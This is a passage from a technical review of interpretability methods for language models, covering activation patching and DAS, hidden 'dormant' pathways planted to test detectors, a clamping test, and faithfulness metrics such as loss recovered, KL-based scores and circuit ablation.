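| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
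| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B activations switch to class A, as intended. But (0, 0, 1, 0) switches because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation, while (0, 0, 1, 1) switches because of unit 1, which natural A activations also use. Both edited activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so distance cannot distinguish the two cases.

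A hidden pathway may also have no effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. At a signal of 0.5, the edited activation that uses unit 3 gives class A, so the edit looks successful. At 0.9, the same edit gives class C, although none of the four natural activations does. Testing an intervention in only one context can therefore miss the problem.

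### The right output by a dormant route

The concern about hidden pathways comes partly from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero on natural inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

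Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1. Replacing the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, through the route the network normally uses. A DAS-style patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch works because the two inputs differ in the disconnected coordinate, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant one.

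All natural activations of this network lie on the line (t, 0, t). The patch through the normal route ends up 2.83 from this line and the patch through the dormant route ends up 2.45 from it, so a researcher who trusted the closer patch would choose the wrong one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small when it had to choose between the names John and Mary. They used DAS to find a direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward layer. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, although replacing all the layer's hidden units increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores, patching reduced the difference by only 13.5%. They concluded that the original patch had created a signal that the layer does not normally carry.

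Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a test based on removing the ignored part can also reject a good explanation. In the three-coordinate network, this test removes 80% of the effect of patching the third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share this signal, so a component that shifts half the logit difference still matters.

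The objection to the test is convincing, but it does not affect the comparison between 46.7% and −8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* proposes this kind of comparison as a general check, since replacing the whole activation requires no training and transfers only what the network computed. In unmodified models, learned directions changed the output, mostly by small amounts and largely through attention, even at sites where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect. These edits need not be large, since the component of the difference between two activations along one direction is never longer than the whole difference.

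A learned patch with a larger effect than patching the whole activation isn't necessarily wrong. Makelov and colleagues found that patching along one direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole activation. After further experiments, they concluded that the direction was faithful to the model's computation.

### Does reducing the distance help?

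If distance from natural activations causes misleading results, reducing it should improve interventions. Grant and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with two informative coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. They trained a small network to sort the activations into ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid, then used DAS to find the informative directions.

One experiment compared the usual DAS training, which rewards the right output, with training on a loss based on natural activations. For example, if an edit should produce an activation with column 1 and row 3, the target is the average of natural activations with those values. The loss combines squared Euclidean distance and cosine similarity to the target, measured only in the directions that DAS treats as meaningful. Training on this loss instead of the usual one reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007,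 and accuracy was above 99% with both. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a small amount of a similar loss to the usual training also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

To test whether smaller distances helped on new data, they divided eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced group, found directions using one group, and tested them on the other. Across 30 training runs, larger earth mover's distances went with lower accuracy on the other group (linear fit, R² = 0.73).

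This is some evidence that distance can predict how well an intervention transfers. The effect was small, since a difference as large as that between 0.032 and 0.007 would correspond to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The runs also used different training losses, which could have affected distance and transfer separately. The residuals were strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may have heavily influenced the fit. More importantly, an intervention can transfer well and still use a hidden pathway, and the experiment had no independent record of which pathway produced each answer.

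### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). Each added unit measures a layer's input along one direction and switches on only above a threshold. They set the threshold above the highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the added units never changed the model's answers to those prompts. An intervention could still switch a unit on by pushing the activations past its threshold.

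The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The 1,405,500 interventions, run in 928 configurations, included whole-activation patches, average differences multiplied by up to 5, and several versions of DAS.

For each intervention that gave the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathways and ran it again. If the answer changed back, they labelled the original result a wrong-mechanism success. They then tested whether three distances at the edited layer could identify these cases:

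- Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural activation.
- Local-PCA distance uses the 30 closest natural activations to find the main directions in which the cloud varies nearby, then measures how far the edited activation lies outside them.
- Mahalanobis distance, which rescales by the variance in each direction, used the 200 directions with the most variance and a separate term for the rest.

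They scored each distance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a genuine one. A value below 0.5 means the distance tends to rank them the wrong way round. On the "he" or "she" task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, reaching 0.82 for GPT-2 on the "is" or "are" task but only 0.28 for Qwen.

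Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the model's decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Suppose the model favours "he" by 4 logits, and each unit of movement shifts the balance by 1 logit towards "she". Without the planted pathway, the edit must move the activation by more than 4 units. If the pathway adds 3 logits towards "she", a movement of 2 units is enough. A movement of 6 units might also activate the pathway, but it counts as genuine because it would succeed without it.

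The distances did better when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions and looked for any in which the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin. Nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances then scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance can therefore help detect that an intervention has disturbed the network, but it was least useful for successful interventions, which are the ones researchers usually draw conclusions from.

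Distance can also flag harmless divergence. In a small artificial classifier, Liu and Chen set the threshold for each of three distances low enough to catch 90% of pernicious cases. At those thresholds, each distance also flagged at least 93% of edits in directions that had no effect on the output.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative is to test whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers:

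1. Run natural prompts and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
2. Run the intervention and record its answer and logit difference.
3. Run it again, but clamp each neuron to the range for that answer. A neuron above its range goes down to the top of the range, and one below it goes up to the bottom. Work through the layers in order, so that each receives the corrected output of the ones before it.
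4. Divide the loss in logit difference by the typical logit difference on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

For example, suppose an intervention gives "she" a margin of 4 logits, clamping reduces the margin to 1, and a typical natural margin is 3. The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, because unusual activity accounted for 3 of the 4 logits, as much as a typical natural margin. A harmless edit that leaves the later neurons unchanged scores zero, however far it moves the activation.

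The next table gives the AUROC among successful interventions. The first three result columns cover planted pathways that push individual neurons outside their natural ranges. The last column covers pathways that spread their signal over 128 neurons and keep each neuron within its range, so only the combination is unusual.

| Model and task | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Clamping | Clamping, in-range pathways |
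|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he/she | 0.35–0.40 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.35–0.38 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.53 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.35–0.44 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.60–0.62 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 |
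| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.21–0.31 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The high clamping scores follow partly from how Liu and Chen defined the correct label. They defined it by switching the new unit off, and clamping a unit that is always zero on natural prompts is almost the same operation. They therefore treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the harder test.

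Clamping each neuron separately usually fails that harder test because no neuron leaves its range. Liu and Chen got better results by first projecting each later layer's activity onto the main directions of variation among the 30 closest natural examples with the same answer. This raised the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. On the "he" or "she" task, the scores were still only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen.

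Distance was also more useful in later layers than in the edited layer. The average distance of later activity from its natural range of variation scored 0.57 to 0.94 among successes that relied on the more visible pathways. Liu and Chen also used this distance as a training penalty. When DAS was trained without the penalty on the "he" or "she" task, using GPT-2 with visible pathways, at least 98.5% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. With the penalty, that share fell to less than 5%, and the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

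The penalty helped less when DAS couldn't use the directions that normally carry the answer. On the same task, it made false successes rarer by lowering the overall success rate, from 66% to 17% for one type of visible pathway and from 34.5% to 30% for another. But at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways. Penalising distance can lead an optimiser to use the normal mechanism when it is available, but when it isn't, the remaining successes can still come from the wrong mechanism.

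The evidence comes from a September 2026 preprint covering two tasks with short, templated prompts. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and clamping's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The finding that nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances fail is better supported, because it recurred across models and random seeds. Experiments with planted pathways can show that a detector may fail, but not how often trained networks contain similar pathways.

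### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the task with John and Mary for all except Pythia-1.4B. They counted the successes that lost more than a typical natural margin. These were at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task for whole-activation patches, average differences and ordinary DAS.

They then made the problem more likely by preventing DAS from using the direction it normally finds and the highest-variance directions. Pythia-6.9B still gave 2,232 successes when they excluded only one high-variance direction, and none of these depended on out-of-range activity. The simplest explanation is that the model also represents the answer in other directions.

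Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one high-variance direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range activity, as did 10 of 71 on the "he" or "she" task. All 59 came from interventions at the final token. Their local-PCA distances were 2.5 to 7 times as large as those of whole-activation patches at the same place, so large distances accompanied suspicious results in this model. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because later layers can compensate for clamping and distort the score.

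The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by pushing neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that did so using in-range combinations. The test also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it does not cover pathways through attention, where *Whose Effect Is It?* found much of the unexplained effect of learned directions.

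## From a distance to a faithfulness score

A replacement that changes the output by 0.1 nats of KL divergence may be excellent or nearly useless. If deleting the activation changes the output by 5 nats, the replacement has preserved almost everything. If deleting it changes the output by only 0.12 nats, the replacement is hardly better than nothing, and the low KL divergence mostly shows that the network barely uses the activation. To separate these cases, researchers compare the replacement with an ablation:

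$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{original}, \text{explained})}{D(\text{original}, \text{ablated})}$$

The explained model is the original network with the replacement in place. It scores 1 if it matches the original exactly, 0 if it is as far from the original as the ablation is, and less than 0 if it is farther. The two cases above score 0.98 and 0.17. One minus the fraction of variance unexplained has the same form, with squared Euclidean distance as $D$ and the mean activation as the ablation.

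### Loss recovered

For SAEs, the most common version uses the loss on real text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original loss, $H^*$ is the loss with SAE reconstructions, and $H_0$ is the loss with zeros in place of the activations. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstructions raise it to 3.1. If zero ablation gives a loss of 10, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.1/7, or 98.6%. If we use mean ablation instead and it gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers 1 − 0.1/2, or 95%. The damage is identical, but the shortfall from 100% is 3.5 times as large.

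Much of the damage from zero ablation may come from removing constants that the network relies on, such as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Restoring those constants then raises a reconstruction's score, even if the reconstruction has lost most of the information about the text. Optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant gives the lowest loss, is the strictest constant reference among the alternatives that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists. If that loss were 4, the SAE in the example would score only 90%.

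### What loss recovered misses

Suppose the original network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a replacement changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next in the text, the loss stays the same and loss recovered is 100%. The KL divergence is still 0.42 nats, because the replacement swaps the probabilities of the other two tokens.

Averaging over a lot of text reduces this problem, because KL is the average extra loss on text that follows the original network's probabilities. In this example, the second token would come next 40% of the time and raise the loss by 1.39, and the third would come next 10% of the time and lower it by 1.39, for an average rise of 0.42. The average rise in loss therefore differs from KL only where the original network's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. A replacement that corrects the network's mistakes can recover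 more than 100% of the loss.

Some of the disagreements that KL detects may not matter to the researcher's claim, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. If a circuit is supposed to explain how a network chooses between "Mary" and "John", it may not matter how the remaining probability is divided among words such as "him" and "the". We can handle this by merging all the other tokens into one category before computing the divergence. The full divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

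$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{merged}} + \sum_g p(g)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{within } g}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the original probability of category $g$. The merged term covers the claim about the names, and the rest measures changes outside that claim.

### How the ablation defines the task

In circuit research, ablating everything outside the circuit also creates the explained model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. It treats a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and whose edges carry one node's output to another.

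ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the value on each edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

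ACDC's results depended on the metric. On the task with John and Mary, it did worse with logit difference than with KL, but it did well on a Python documentation task with that task's own metric. It missed the heads that lower the correct answer's logit when it used logit difference, and it found them with KL only at very small thresholds.

The results also depended on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain why in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. One of the programs computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same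 for every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge seems essential only when zeros erase the positions.

Conmy and colleagues used an answer key that included the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the corrupted activations, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. Either key can be right, depending on whether we count working out the positions as part of the task.

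Miller and colleagues also retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which earlier researchers had identified by hand for the task with John and Mary. Its original score was 87%, meaning that the circuit alone produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. Small changes to the test moved the score a long way:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
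| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that name the correct person second instead of first | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%. Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median well over 100%, which is worrying because this test best matches the original hypothesis about the circuit.

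*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect of name order in four GPT-2 circuits, each found using a different set of prompts. All four scored 0.32 to 0.45 higher when the correct name came second. Even the circuit found using prompts with the correct name first scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the correct name second. The order of the names in the test prompts therefore affected the score more than the order in the prompts used to find the circuit.

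The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an output that is correct only when components A and B are both correct. Putting A's clean activation into a corrupted run restores nothing, because B is still corrupted, but putting A's corrupted activation into a clean run breaks the output. If either component is enough by itself, the results reverse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) handles this by measuring the effect of the same set of attention heads under removal and under patching in both directions. This is more informative than a single score because it shows how much the result depends on the method.

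A circuit that passes one ablation test may fail a stricter one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks its circuits with mean ablation, but acknowledges that averages can create unnatural activations and remove variation that the network needs. It considers causal scrubbing as an alternative, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Early results suggested that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

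### Matching the reference to the test

A score of zero should mean that the explanation contributes nothing, but this holds only if the reference model ablates everything that the explained model could have kept. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this by using an empty circuit as the reference:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

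Here $m$ is the chosen metric, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component replaced by its mean.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses a similar formula with a mismatched reference. To test a circuit, it ablates only the feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards that are outside the circuit, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers intact. Its reference model has every attention head and feed-forward neuron ablated. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score well above zero, because the intact parts of the network would still contribute to the output.

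A high score can also be misleading if the network has several ways to do the task. One check is to ablate the circuit itself and see whether performance collapses. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports an example from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A comparison set of attention heads scored higher than the proposed circuit on several languages when the other heads were set to zero, but removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that high scores under zero ablation can come from redundancy, or from removing heads that interfere with the task.

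Random circuits provide another reference point. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures the KL divergence between the output distributions of the full model and each circuit at the last token, then compares each circuit with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges. All 75 circuits ranked above every random set. This is probably an easy test, because few random sets of edges would usefully connect the input to the output. But it controls for size, which matters because larger circuits usually score higher. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%.

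### Averaging over tokens

Suppose a replacement causes KL divergences of 0.01 and 0.1 at two tokens, and the ablation causes divergences of 0.02 and 10. There are two natural ways to combine them:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each token, then average | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.745 |
| Add the distances, then divide | – | – | 1 − 0.11/10.02 = 0.989 |

Dividing the sums gives the same result as averaging the token scores with weights proportional to the ablated divergence. The second token gets 99.8% of the weight because the ablation has almost no effect on the first. This weighting is reasonable for measuring how much of the activation's total effect the replacement preserves, but it can hide consistent failures on tokens where the effect is small.

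Averaging the ratios gives every token equal weight, but it is unstable when the ablated divergence is close to zero. If the divergence at the first token rose from 0.01 to 0.2, its score would fall to −9 and the average to about −4. Dividing the sums would still give 0.97.

Miller and colleagues encountered this problem in the circuit for John and Mary. The original researchers had averaged the logit differences before dividing. Averaging per-prompt percentages instead gave substantially higher scores, the opposite of the effect in the two-token example. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Scores for the middle half of the prompts still spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting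 the worst case as well as the average.

An average can hide the same problem even without ratios. Suppose one replacement has a KL divergence of 0.01 at 980 tokens and 5 at the other 20, while another has a divergence of 0.11 at all 1,000. Both means are about 0.11, but the first replacement has a lower median (0.01 against 0.11) and a higher 99th percentile (5 against 0.11). Reporting all three shows that the first replacement is usually very accurate but fails badly on 2% of tokens. In the March 2024 experiment on SAE errors in GPT-2 Small, the distribution of KL divergences showed that a general shift, not just a few extreme tokens, had raised the mean.

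### One huge token

A score based on distances between activations also depends on whether we treat all the activations from a passage as one long vector or score each token separately. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's massive activations dominate the pooled score. Suppose a replacement reproduces the first token's activations exactly and sets those of the other 127 tokens to zero. With zero ablation as the reference, its pooled score is 99.3%, but its average score per token is 0.8%.

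Karvonen and colleagues exclude start, end and padding tokens from all their evaluations because some SAEs are not trained on them. This also removes the huge first-token activation in models that begin every text with a start token, but it would not help with Qwen3-4B, which has none. Excluding the first position, or scoring it separately, works whether or not the model uses a start token.

### Good reconstructions and useful features

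Even a carefully calculated score may not identify the SAE most useful to researchers. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and compared them on eight measures. When each token had fewer than 100 active features, the ranking by loss recovered in Gemma, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU.

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, came only fifth. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, they did best on five of the eight measures. These included three tests of how cleanly features represent concepts:

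- Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails on some examples because more specific features have taken over. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest.
- RAVEL tests whether changing an SAE's features can alter one fact without affecting others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting professions, and tests whether zeroing a few features removes that influence.

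Gated SAEs also did better than P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. Increasing the number of available features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered but worsened absorption for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

Most of the other tests measure something other than faithfulness, so these results don't show that loss recovered is a poor measure of it. Features can score high on faithfulness and still be of no use to a researcher. For example, Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline that rotates the activations onto their principal directions. It reconstructs the activations perfectly, but nearly every direction is active on every token, so it explains very little.

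The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may also depend on the model. They had no advantage at removing spurious correlations in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents the relevant concepts less well. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

### Choosing layers by KL

Distances can also help choose which teacher layers to put into a student model. In the July 2026 study *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, output KL worked much better for this than the cosine similarity of last-layer activations. The study's method, KLPatch, separately tries replacing each remaining student layer with the corresponding teacher layers, and measures the KL divergence between the patched model's output and the teacher's on 64 text samples. It keeps the one replacement with the lowest divergence, then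 repeats.

The resulting order had higher average accuracy across model sizes than all 200 random orders for Qwen3-4B and Pythia-6.9B, and than 199 of the 200 for Qwen3-8B. Replacing layers from first to last did even better on Pythia-6.9B.

The study also compared two ways of ranking all the layers once, before replacing any of them. Running the rest of the network and measuring KL at the final output gave better results than decoding each layer's activations with the logit lens and measuring KL between the decoded distributions.

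The replacement order with the best accuracy did not have the lowest loss on real text. Replacing Qwen3-8B's layers from last to first gave a lower average normalised perplexity than KLPatch (0.318 compared with 0.357) but also a lower average accuracy score (0.495 compared with 0.571), so choosing between them by perplexity on that text would have favoured the less accurate models.

The study's goal was to build good models of intermediate size, not to explain how a network works, so it gives only indirect evidence about faithfulness. The KL criterion also failed on Llama-3.2-3B, where KLPatch did much worse than replacing layers from first to last. Making KLPatch start with the first layer fixed the problem. KLPatch considers only the immediate effect of each replacement, so it can reject one that would help later. Activation similarity gave a clue to the cause. The outputs of the first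 two layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 in Llama, compared with 0.81 to 0.96 in the other three models.
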